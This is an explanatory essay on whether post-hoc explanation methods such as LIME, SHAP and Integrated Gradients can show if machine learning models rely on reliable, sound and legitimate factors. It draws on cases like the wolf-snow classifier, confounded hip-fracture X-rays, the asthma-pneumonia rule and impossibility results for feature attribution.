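# Can explanations of complex models show whether their decisions rest on sound factors?

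## Explaining a model after the fact, and the claim that this allows an audit

Post-hoc explanation methods describe what a trained machine learning model does. They are separate from the model and usually produce a short list of the features that raised or lowered its output. The best-known are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017. Developers use these explanations to find faults, and companies use them to give customers reasons for decisions. Some researchers and regulators also recommend them for audits, in which a person reads the explanation and judges whether the model relies on acceptable factors.

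### Why nobody can simply read the rule

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns a category or a score. Developers choose a general form of function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and collect examples labeled with the right answer. A training procedure, rather than a person, then sets the classifier's rule by adjusting the parameters until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Anything that distinguishes examples with different labels can end up in the rule, including accidents of how someone collected the data.

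Some trained models are easy to read. EDPS (2025), guidance for EU institutions from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives the example of a house-price formula that starts at 100,000 and adds 50 for each square metre, 10,000 for each room and 30,000 for each point on a rating of the postal code. An extra room adds 10,000 to the price of every house, and anyone who thinks that figure is wrong can point to it. The guidance contrasts this formula with a convolutional neural network (a model that slides learned filters over an image) that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays.

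Engineers can print every parameter of such a network, but the printout helps very little. Deep networks have a great many parameters and do a large amount of non-linear calculation, as the Bank for International Settlements notes in a 2025 paper on how financial regulators can deal with the problem. The effect of one input therefore depends on the values of the others. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), put the number of interdependent variables in the millions and think it extremely hard to convey them to a layperson in a form that person could reason with. The parameters also carry no labels such as "fluid in the left lung". An image network works on pixel values, which do not correspond to the concepts people think in, as Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues point out in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017).

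A post-hoc method leaves the network as it is and examines how the output responds to the input. Most of the common methods are also local, meaning they explain the output for a single input, such as one X-ray or one applicant. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour. According to BIS, individual customers mainly want local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators have a greater need for global ones. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, warn that a feature can matter a lot near one input but very little across the model as a whole, or the reverse.

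Here, a decision factor is any property of the input that the model's output depends on, whether or not people have a name for it. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the model's decision factors.

### Methods that score each feature

A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature a score for its share in the output. The simplest version uses the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with the observation that the weights of a linear model show directly how much each pixel matters. A deep network's score $S(x)$ is far from linear, but in the neighbourhood of a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

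$$S(x) \approx w^{\top}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

Each entry of $w$ measures how fast the score changes when one pixel changes slightly. Plotting the absolute values of these entries as an image gives a saliency map, which is brightest at the pixels where a small change would affect the score most.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also fits a simple function near the input, but it needs only the model's outputs. For a photograph, the procedure first cuts the image into patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, runs the model on every copy and records the scores. It then fits a linear model that predicts those scores from the presence or absence of each patch, and copies close to the original count for more in the fit. In symbols:

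$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is the simple stand-in from a family $G$, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is the string of ones and zeros that records which patches the copy keeps. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks with distance from the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of patches in the explanation. For text, words replace patches. The choice of building blocks limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of patches can convey the sepia tone, because it covers the whole picture.

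SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in a set $S$ have the values of the case at hand and the remaining features vary. With a set $N$ of $M$ features, the share of feature $i$ is

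$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The formula amounts to revealing the features one at a time, recording how much the expected output changes when feature $i$ is revealed, and averaging that change over every possible order. The expected output starts at the average over the data and ends at the output for this case, so the SHAP values always sum to the difference between the two. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only additive attribution that meets three conditions: the shares sum to that difference, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They draw the unrevealed features from their distribution given the revealed ones. The widely used version that Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations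 Informative?* ignores that dependence and draws them from their overall distribution.

The SHAP values for a loan model with two features can be worked out by hand. Suppose the score is 0.5 + 0.3 × income − 0.4 × debt, where income is 1 for a high earner and 0 otherwise, and debt is 1 for a person with large debts and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that among applicants each feature is equally often 0 and 1, independently of the other. The average score is then 0.5 + 0.15 − 0.20 = 0.45. An applicant with a high income and large debts scores 0.40. Someone who knows only that this applicant's income is high expects a score of 0.60, which is 0.15 above the average. Learning about the debt lowers the expected score by 0.20, to 0.40. In the opposite order, the expected score falls by 0.20 to 0.25 and then rises by 0.15 to 0.40, so each feature changes it by the same amount as before. The SHAP values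 are therefore +0.15 for income and −0.20 for debt, and their sum, −0.05, is the applicant's score minus the average.

Neither value equals the coefficient in the formula, because SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant. The reference input or distribution that an attribution method uses for its comparison is its baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, make the case for having one by way of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient explanation gives $x$ no credit, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

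$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The attributions always sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture.

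With a baseline of low income and no large debts, Integrated Gradients gives +0.30 and −0.40 for the loan applicant. Both pairs of numbers are correct for the same model and the same person, and they differ only because the baselines differ. Two methods can also disagree when they share a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while a Shapley-style average splits it equally, and they call preferring one over the other "somewhat subjective". In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) distinguish methods that approximate the model near the input, such as gradients and LIME, from methods that rely on a baseline, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They prove that the baseline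 methods can mislead.

### Rules, counterfactuals and two other approaches

An anchor is an if-then rule that is true of the input and almost guarantees the model's prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, require the prediction to stay the same for a minimum share of altered inputs that still satisfy the rule, which they set at 95%. Among the rules that qualify, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of inputs the rule applies to. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the presence of "not" and "bad". With those two words in place, the model almost always predicts a positive review, whatever the other words are.

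A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have received a different decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. Ideally, the method finds the smallest change that alters the outcome. Suppose the lender using the small loan model approves every score of 0.5 or more. The applicant who scores 0.40 is refused, and the counterfactual is that without the large debts the score would have been 0.80. "Large debts" is also an anchor for the refusal, because applicants with large debts score 0.40 or 0.10, depending on income, and both scores are below 0.5. This anchor covers half of all applicants.

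Kim and colleagues measure how strongly a prediction responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures, for instance how much stripes matter to the prediction "zebra". *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates how much removing each training example would change a prediction, and ranks the examples by that effect.

### The case for reading explanations as audits

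Ribeiro and colleagues made an early, clear version of the audit claim in the LIME paper. They argue that people usually have prior knowledge of the field in which a model works, and can use it to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasoning behind it. Their example is a doctor who sees a prediction of flu together with the symptoms that counted for it (sneezing, headache) and the one that counted against it (no fatigue). The doctor uses medical training to judge the prediction. The argument relies mainly on such task knowledge, meaning what a person already knows or believes about how features relate to the outcome.

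People make this claim because accuracy tests have a real weakness. Developers normally test a model on examples they held back from training, and those examples share the peculiarities of the training data. The LIME paper cites a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to predict the diagnosis in both the training and test data. A model that relied on the ID would have scored well on the test, but an explanation that listed "patient ID" would have exposed the fault.

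Ribeiro and colleagues also studied a classifier that sorted internet newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of held-back posts right. The explanations included words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many of the suspect features, did worse on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so a developer who compared the two only on held-back posts would have chosen the wrong model.

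The anchors paper contains an audit of this kind. For a model that predicted whether people released from prison would be re-arrested, one of the rules covered unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude from the prominence of race and gender in such rules that the model would be unfair in bail decisions. They add that these rules describe the model's behaviour on only part of the possible inputs.

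Regulators have since adopted the idea. EDPS says explainability is necessary partly to make a model's errors and biases easy to identify and the system auditable. It names LIME and SHAP as techniques to consider. In its X-ray example, a LIME heatmap of the regions behind a diagnosis helps radiologists understand the model's reasoning. BIS lists SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations for financial supervisors. It also reports advice from the international body of insurance supervisors that insurers' use of complex models could depend on their using such tools, with due recognition of the tools' limits.

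### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known evidence that explanations can expose a bad model is a small experiment in the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs picked by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear method, using image features from Google's pre-trained Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

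The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were right. The two errors were a wolf without snow, labelled a husky, and a husky in snow, labelled a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible factor.

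| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible factor | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is large and hard to attribute to chance, but its cause is less certain. Every student saw the same pictures twice, and no comparison group saw them again without explanations, so some of the 13 extra students might have noticed the snow anyway. The evidence on trust is weaker still. Seventeen students already distrusted the model before seeing any explanation. All the students judged the same bad model, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations would also have turned them against a good one. Later experiments with people added such comparisons. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small.

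Snow was also very easy to recognise. It fills large, continuous areas of a photograph, which suits a method that highlights patches, and it has an everyday name. Everyone knows that a husky standing in snow is still a husky, so the students needed no special training to see that the model had learned a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

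### The audit argument

The step from reading an explanation to passing judgement on a model depends on four premises. Together they make up the audit argument:

1. The explanation correctly reports what the model depends on.
2. The reader can identify the factor reported.
3. The reader knows enough to judge that factor.
4. The verdict on the factor supports a verdict on the decision or the model.

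If any one of the premises fails, the conclusion no longer follows, however convincing the explanation looks. The second premise fails if a heatmap faithfully highlights the lower left of an X-ray but a radiologist cannot tell whether the model responded to a shadow in the lung, the edge of a rib or a mark from the scanner. The third fails if a lender's auditor understands that a model gives weight to the hour at which people apply but does not know whether that hour has any bearing on repayment.

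The wolf case satisfies the first three premises unusually well. Ribeiro and colleagues had planted the factor and confirmed its effect on 60 photographs, so they could check the explanations against a known answer. The students could see and name the snow, and they knew how to judge it. An auditor of a real model has no known answer to check explanations against, and Günther and colleagues prove that several standard methods can be uninformative for sufficiently complex models.

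The fourth premise is less simple even here. The 60 photographs showed that snow governed the classifier's answers in general, which is good reason to reject the model but no reason to reject each of its decisions. Eight of the ten decisions that the students saw were correct, and the classifier had relied on snow for those too.

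## Reliable, sound and legitimate factors

An auditor can mean three things by the verdict on a factor in the fourth premise of the audit argument. A factor is reliable if it still predicts the outcome where people use the model. It is sound if it has a real connection to what the model judges, rather than an accidental one created by how someone collected the data. It is legitimate if basing the decision on it is legally and morally acceptable. The snow in the wolf photographs was neither reliable nor sound, so the students could reject it without deciding which fault mattered to them, but other factors pass one of these tests and fail another.

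In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) imagine a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. If the faster runners in one group happen to prefer blue, the rule will fail with the next group. But suppose everyone buys from one supplier, which makes all shoes below size 8 red and the rest blue, and runners with bigger feet are faster. Choosing runners in blue sneakers will then produce a fast team every year, although colour has no effect on speed. Colour is an unsound factor, but it is reliable as long as the supplier keeps to the same colours, and the coach may have no way of knowing when that changes.

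### Hip fractures and the scanner

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, about 3% of which came from patients with a fracture. The network reached an AUC of 0.78. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The same image features also distinguished the two most common scanner models, with an AUC of 1.00.

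Most of the recorded facts about patients and hospital routine, such as the scanner or the urgency of the order, were associated with fractures. To find out how much the network's predictions depended on these facts, the researchers built new test sets that paired every X-ray with a fracture with one without a fracture from a similar patient. Each successive set matched the patients in more respects.

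| How they chose the X-rays without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

In the last test the network did no better than guessing. Its earlier success had come from the matched variables, and it had detected little or nothing of the fractures themselves.

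Later papers often simplify this result. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites it as an example of a model relying on the scanner type. But Badgeley and colleagues never matched the X-rays on the scanner alone, so their result concerns the variables as a group. Some of these, such as a recent fall, have a real connection to broken hips, but the scanner does not, since the choice of machine doesn't affect whether a hip is broken.

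Whether this matters depends partly on how the hospital uses the model. Badgeley and colleagues accept that a system working on its own can benefit from such information, but a radiologist who reads its score alongside the patient's history will unknowingly count the same evidence twice. They simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as if the two were independent, which gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both. They also tested another group's hip-fracture network, which was trained on Australian X-rays and analysed a close-up of the joint. Its AUC was 0.99 with or without matching, which suggests that a network can do this task without such shortcuts, although fewer variables were available to match on.

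### Asthma and pneumonia

Unlike the scanner, which has nothing to do with the disease, asthma is plainly relevant to pneumonia, but it led to a more dangerous mistake. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the programs tested learned readable rules, including the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

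The pattern was true in the data. Asthma patients who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without that treatment, and their risk without hospital care is much higher than average.

Testing the rule on held-back patients from the same records would have confirmed it, because those patients had received the same care. The records showed patients' risk of death with the treatment they got, but the hospital needed to know their risk if they were not admitted. The factor would have stopped being reliable once doctors acted on it. Doctors also needed to know the factor's direction, because a doctor who saw only that a model gave weight to asthma would probably have approved.

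The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project chose logistic regression anyway, because the researchers knew how to correct the asthma problem in a neural network but could not tell what else it had learned. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on the records of 14,199 of these patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the old neural network had probably learned similar things about chest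 pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed, because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them.

People could read these models directly, so they knew what the models depended on. To judge the asthma rule, they still needed knowledge about intensive care that the model did not contain.

### "No meaningful connection"

Researchers usually call an unsound factor a spurious signal. Adebayo and colleagues define it as a signal with "no meaningful connection" to the process that generates the data for the task. Their example is a hospital's tag on a hand X-ray, when the task is to estimate the patient's age from the bones. They add that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise.

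Applying the definition requires that expertise, because its wording leaves open which signals are spurious. Taken literally, the process that generated the pneumonia records includes the decision to send asthma patients to intensive care, and the process that generated the hip X-rays includes the choice of scanner, so neither signal would be spurious. To exclude them, someone has to decide which parts of the process belong to the task (the disease, the bone) and which are only hospital routine, because the data do not show this.

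Statisticians use a stricter definition, which counts any correlation that is not causal as spurious. Machine learning researchers rarely use it. Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers on the subject in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found causal definitions in only 12. The others objected to a correlation for one or more of four reasons: it would not generalise to new data (44% of papers), it was irrelevant to the task (36%), it could do harm (28%), or a human would not use it (18%).

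Three of these complaints roughly match the verdicts that a factor is unreliable, unsound or illegitimate. The complaint that a human would not use the factor matches none of them. A model may well pick up something real that people have never noticed, and an auditor who rejects unfamiliar factors would reject it too.

The causal definition has its own difficulty, because a correlation can be useful for prediction without being causal. Bell and Wang give the example of the height of the tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because the moon's phase affects both. Neither causes the other, but measuring the light would predict the tides fairly well. They conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and mostly reflects what the developer or user wants. Those wants do determine the choice of task, but once the task is fixed, much no longer depends on them,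 such as whether a scanner can cause a hip fracture.

In practice, experts apply the definition by asking whether a factor could plausibly cause the outcome. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) gives developers a checklist that includes flagging variables that are clinically implausible as causes but may occur with the outcome because of workflow or equipment, such as an instrument that surgeons use mainly at one stage of a disease. Experts can flag only the variables they think of. The checklist also includes looking for hidden associations in the data and altering suspect features to see whether the predictions change.

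### Why a faithful explanation of an accurate model is not enough

It is tempting to think that better models and better explanations would make this outside knowledge unnecessary. If a model predicts perfectly, and the explanation describes the model perfectly, the explanation ought to describe the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this does not follow. Their subject is scientists who explain a model in order to learn about the thing it predicts, but the argument also applies to an auditor who wants to know whether a factor is sound. It has five steps:

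1. To check whether an explanation is faithful, one compares it with the model. A good result tells us what the model does.
2. To check whether a model is reliable, one compares its predictions with actual outcomes. A good result gives us a reason to believe its predictions.
3. A claim about the structure of the world is a claim about how those outcomes come about: their causes, their mechanisms, and what would have happened under other conditions.
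4. Neither check compares the workings of the model with the workings of the world.
5. Two models can therefore do equally well on both checks when only one of them works as the world does.

It follows that no way of combining the two results can pick out the right model, and raising both to perfection changes nothing.

Oh and Jin support the fifth step with an example about chest X-rays. Suppose that in every hospital where the models can be tested, sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones. One model relies on the lungs and another on posture, but their predictions are identical, so accuracy tests cannot distinguish them. Testing in more hospitals does not help if posture and disease are correlated there too. Faithful explanations would show that one model uses the lungs and the other uses posture, but not which factor is genuine. The models' predictions would differ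 only for a sick patient who lay as healthy patients do, and arranging such a case requires some knowledge of the disease.

Their most extreme case is a model that agrees with the world on every possible input and uses no spurious signal. Even then, its internal steps may differ from those that produce the outcome in nature, because many mechanisms can yield the same behaviour. A scientist who reads the mechanism off the model would be right only by luck. This is more worrying for a scientist than for an auditor, because the model makes no wrong predictions, and a method like SHAP, which uses only outputs, would give its features the same scores as it would give those of the real process. Only the mechanism between inputs and outputs stays hidden, and a lender or a hospital can often do without it. The posture case is more serious for audits, because the auditor's knowledge of the task has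 to supply what the two checks leave out.

The main objection comes from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. On this view, a model that predicts outcomes well enough justifies some beliefs about the world, whether or not its internal workings resemble the world. Oh and Jin agree that if a model has a strong record, one may believe its next prediction without knowing why it is right. They deny that the record justifies beliefs about mechanisms, since accuracy would be the same if the mechanism were different.

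Another reply is to build causal knowledge into the model, so that it can only work through the right parts. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a model can describe the world's structure, to the extent that the designers built that structure in. But that knowledge comes from the designers, not from either check.

Explanations have a more modest use as a source of hypotheses. If an accurate model depends on some feature, that feature may be worth investigating. But this use also requires outside support, such as an existing theory, evidence from a similar system that scientists already understand, or an experiment. Without that support, researchers can't distinguish a promising lead from a quirk of the training data. According to *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), researchers know that their explanations only describe models, yet they often imply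 that the effects they find also exist in the world.

### Typing errors and credit

People may disagree about whether a factor should be used even when it predicts well. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016 in *On the Rise of FinTechs*. The shop delivered goods before collecting payment, so each order was in effect a small loan. It had a credit bureau score for 254,808 of the purchases. It also recorded ten facts that customers reveal by visiting the site and registering, including their device type, the time of day, their email provider and whether they mistyped their email address.

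These trivial facts predicted default slightly better than the bureau score. The AUC was 69.6% for the digital footprint, 68.3% for the bureau score and 73.6% for the two together. The AUCs fell by less than one percentage point when the researchers tested their formulas on customers they had not used to fit them. In the abstract of the journal version (2020), the researchers claim only that the footprint matches the bureau score. Among customers with a bureau score, 0.94% defaulted. The rate was 1.07% for iOS orders, 1.79% for Android orders, 1.97% for orders placed at night and 5.09% for the roughly 1% of customers who mistyped their email address.

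The factors were reliable in this shop and period, but it is harder to say whether they are sound. Berg and colleagues suggest that they stand in for income, character and reputation. Owning an Apple phone, for example, is one of the best predictors of a high income. But the researchers do not try to establish which of these explains any particular variable. The factors may not stay reliable, because customers who learn what lenders look at can change their habits.

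The footprint worked about as well for the 15,591 purchases by customers without a bureau score, so it could open up credit to people whom banks cannot currently assess. But its use also raises two concerns about legitimacy that a higher AUC would not settle. Berg and colleagues expect regulators to ask whether the footprint stands in for characteristics that lenders may not use, such as race, gender or religion. They also worry that people could become afraid to express themselves online because a lender may be watching.

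### What legitimacy demands beyond accuracy

Barocas and colleagues argue that a decision can be consistent and still arbitrary, as when a coach always picks players by sneaker colour even though colour does nothing to produce a winning team. When a decision matters a great deal to someone's life, they argue, whoever makes it owes that person a justification, and this holds for private companies as well as governments. Predictive accuracy is one possible justification, but the chapter gives several reasons why it may not be enough.

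Whether a factor is legitimate can depend on how much control people have over it. Nobody can change their country of birth, so a decision based on it leaves them no way to obtain a different result. Some other characteristics can be changed only by people with enough money or freedom, such as loan applicants who are able to move to a better neighbourhood. Legitimacy can also depend on whether people are responsible for the factor. Many American states restrict car insurers' use of events such as the death of a spouse or child. A bereavement can cause financial hardship, which makes a person more likely to claim for a minor accident, so the factor may be both reliable and sound. The law still restricts its use because the customer is not to blame. Using only factors that people can easily change creates a different problem, because people may change the factor to get a better decision without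 changing the outcome it was supposed to predict.

A list of factors does not show whether a model meets every requirement. What the model predicts also has to be a good stand-in for the decision's goal. Barocas and colleagues recall a health care algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their costs. Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. It would have done so even if every factor in an explanation of the model had been a sound predictor of cost. A decision may also be wrong because of what the system leaves out. The chapter mentions a home care assessment form that asked about foot problems, where the assessor entered that there were none because the patient was an amputee. People therefore need a way to add information and contest the result.

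Explanations can still reveal a factor that should not be there, but the absence of such a factor does not make the system legitimate. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) treat legitimacy as the prior question of whether a system should have power over people at all, and fairness as the question of how it should use that power. In their view, much of the existing work confuses legitimacy with public acceptance or with qualities such as accuracy and efficiency. They draw instead on theories that base the state's authority on consent, on reasons that the public can accept or on democratic authorisation.

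The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) argues that explanation is a condition of legitimate power, because reasonably competent members of a political community must be able to determine whether those in power exercise it legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful must therefore be able to explain their decisions, including the computer systems behind them. A bank that bases refusals on typing errors would have to explain why it is entitled to judge people that way, and a SHAP value for the typing error does not explain this.

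## What a local explanation establishes about the model

Auditors have to know which factors a model uses before they can judge whether those factors are sound. The first premise of the audit argument is therefore that the explanation identifies them correctly. Unless someone has planted the factor, as with the snow behind the wolves, auditors need some other reason to infer the model's behavior from its explanation.

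### Early warnings

At a minimum, an explanation should change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced two tests of this for image networks. The parameter randomization test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compares the saliency maps from before and after. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that hardly changes can't show what the network learned. The data randomization test compares maps from a network trained on the correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, the maps of two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights or the training data.

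*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that a method can fail the parameter test on one task and pass it on another. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted that object, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. Even passing is weak evidence, because a map can change with the weights and still mislead people about what the weights do.

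*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compares six explanation methods, using eight models and four datasets, and finds that the methods often disagree. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to settle them.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave different values in the small loan model only because their baselines differed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, organise the methods by five such choices: how to value a set of known features, the reference input, the path from the reference to the case, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for what the scores must add up to. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. Without that information, an auditor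 with two conflicting rankings cannot tell whether one method has failed or the two have measured different things.

Rankings can also conflict even when the method and the baseline stay the same. If two features carry nearly the same information, several models may fit the data equally well while relying on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can at once be faithful to the model, stay the same across equally good models, and put every pair of features in order. In gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, the favoured feature is overweighted by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the signal that each tree captures. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the factor is about 1.9.

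SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model, but those values describe only that trained model. If an auditor finds income at the top of the list and postal code far below it, the order may still reverse when the lender retrains on the same data.

### Three models with one feature

Bilodeau and colleagues studied how much an auditor can infer about the model's behaviour near the case, even when the attribution is exact and the auditor knows the baseline. Their theorem, published in PNAS in 2024, applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

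Completeness means that the attributions sum to the output for the case minus the output, or average output, for the baseline. Linearity concerns models that are sums of simpler ones, whose attributions must add up in the same way. For a model that adds up separate functions of single features, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, SHAP and Integrated Gradients therefore give feature $j$ the value of its own function at the case minus that function's value, or average value, at the baseline:

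$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_j(X_j)\bigr]$$

The difficulty already appears with a single feature $t$. Let the baseline be 0 and the case be 1, and consider three models:

| | Rule | Attribution | Slope at the case | Output if $t$ rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $t$ | 1 | +1 | 1.1 |
| Model B | $2t$ up to 0.75, then $3-2t$ | 1 | −2 | 0.8 |
| Model C | $-2t$ up to 0.5, then $2t-2$ | 0 | +2 | 0.2 |

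All three models output 0 at the baseline. Models A and B both output 1 at the case, so completeness alone makes the attribution 1 for both. But a small increase in the feature raises Model A's output and lowers Model B's, so taking the positive attribution as advice to increase $t$ would help an applicant under Model A and hurt one under Model B.

Model C creates a different risk, because an auditor could mistake its attribution of 0 for evidence that it ignores the feature. At this case, the model responds to small changes in the feature twice as strongly as Model A does. The attribution is 0 because the model's output fell on the way from the baseline and then rose by the same amount.

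Each of these attributions gives the exact difference between the model's output at the case and its output at the baseline. The error is to treat that difference as a description of how the model responds near the case.

### No better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem by treating the reader of an explanation as someone who runs a hypothesis test to decide between two statements about the model near a case $x$. An applicant who wants a better decision might test whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the score. An auditor looking for a spurious signal might test whether changing the feature leaves the output unchanged or changes it by at least some minimum amount.

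Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the set of models for which the first statement is true and $\mathcal{F}_1$ the set for which the second is true. The reader sees the attribution $\Phi(f,x)$ and applies some rule $h$, which gives the probability of choosing the second statement. Any rule is allowed, including one that uses the attributions of all the features. Its quality depends on how often it is right in the least favourable case of each kind:

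$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_0}\bigl[1-h(\Phi(f,x))\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_1}h(\Phi(f,x))$$

A person who ignores the explanation and picks the second statement with probability $p$ scores $1-p$ on specificity and $p$ on sensitivity, for a total of 1. The theorem says that a reader who uses a complete and linear attribution can't do better in the worst case:

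$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)+\mathrm{Sens}(h)\le 1$$

Models A and B have the same attribution, so a rule that uses only the attribution has to treat them alike. If it returns "increasing $t$ lowers the output" with probability $p$, it is right about Model B with probability $p$ and about Model A with probability $1-p$.

The proof extends this to many features and to baselines that are distributions. It requires a baseline that reaches beyond the neighbourhood the reader is asking about, and a class of models rich enough to combine a given behaviour near the case with different shapes further away. Functions made of a few straight pieces are enough, and neural networks can easily represent them. Bending one feature's function far from the case changes its average over the baseline, and so its attribution, without changing anything near the case. For either statement about the local behaviour, there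 is therefore a model that makes it true and has exactly the attribution the reader sees.

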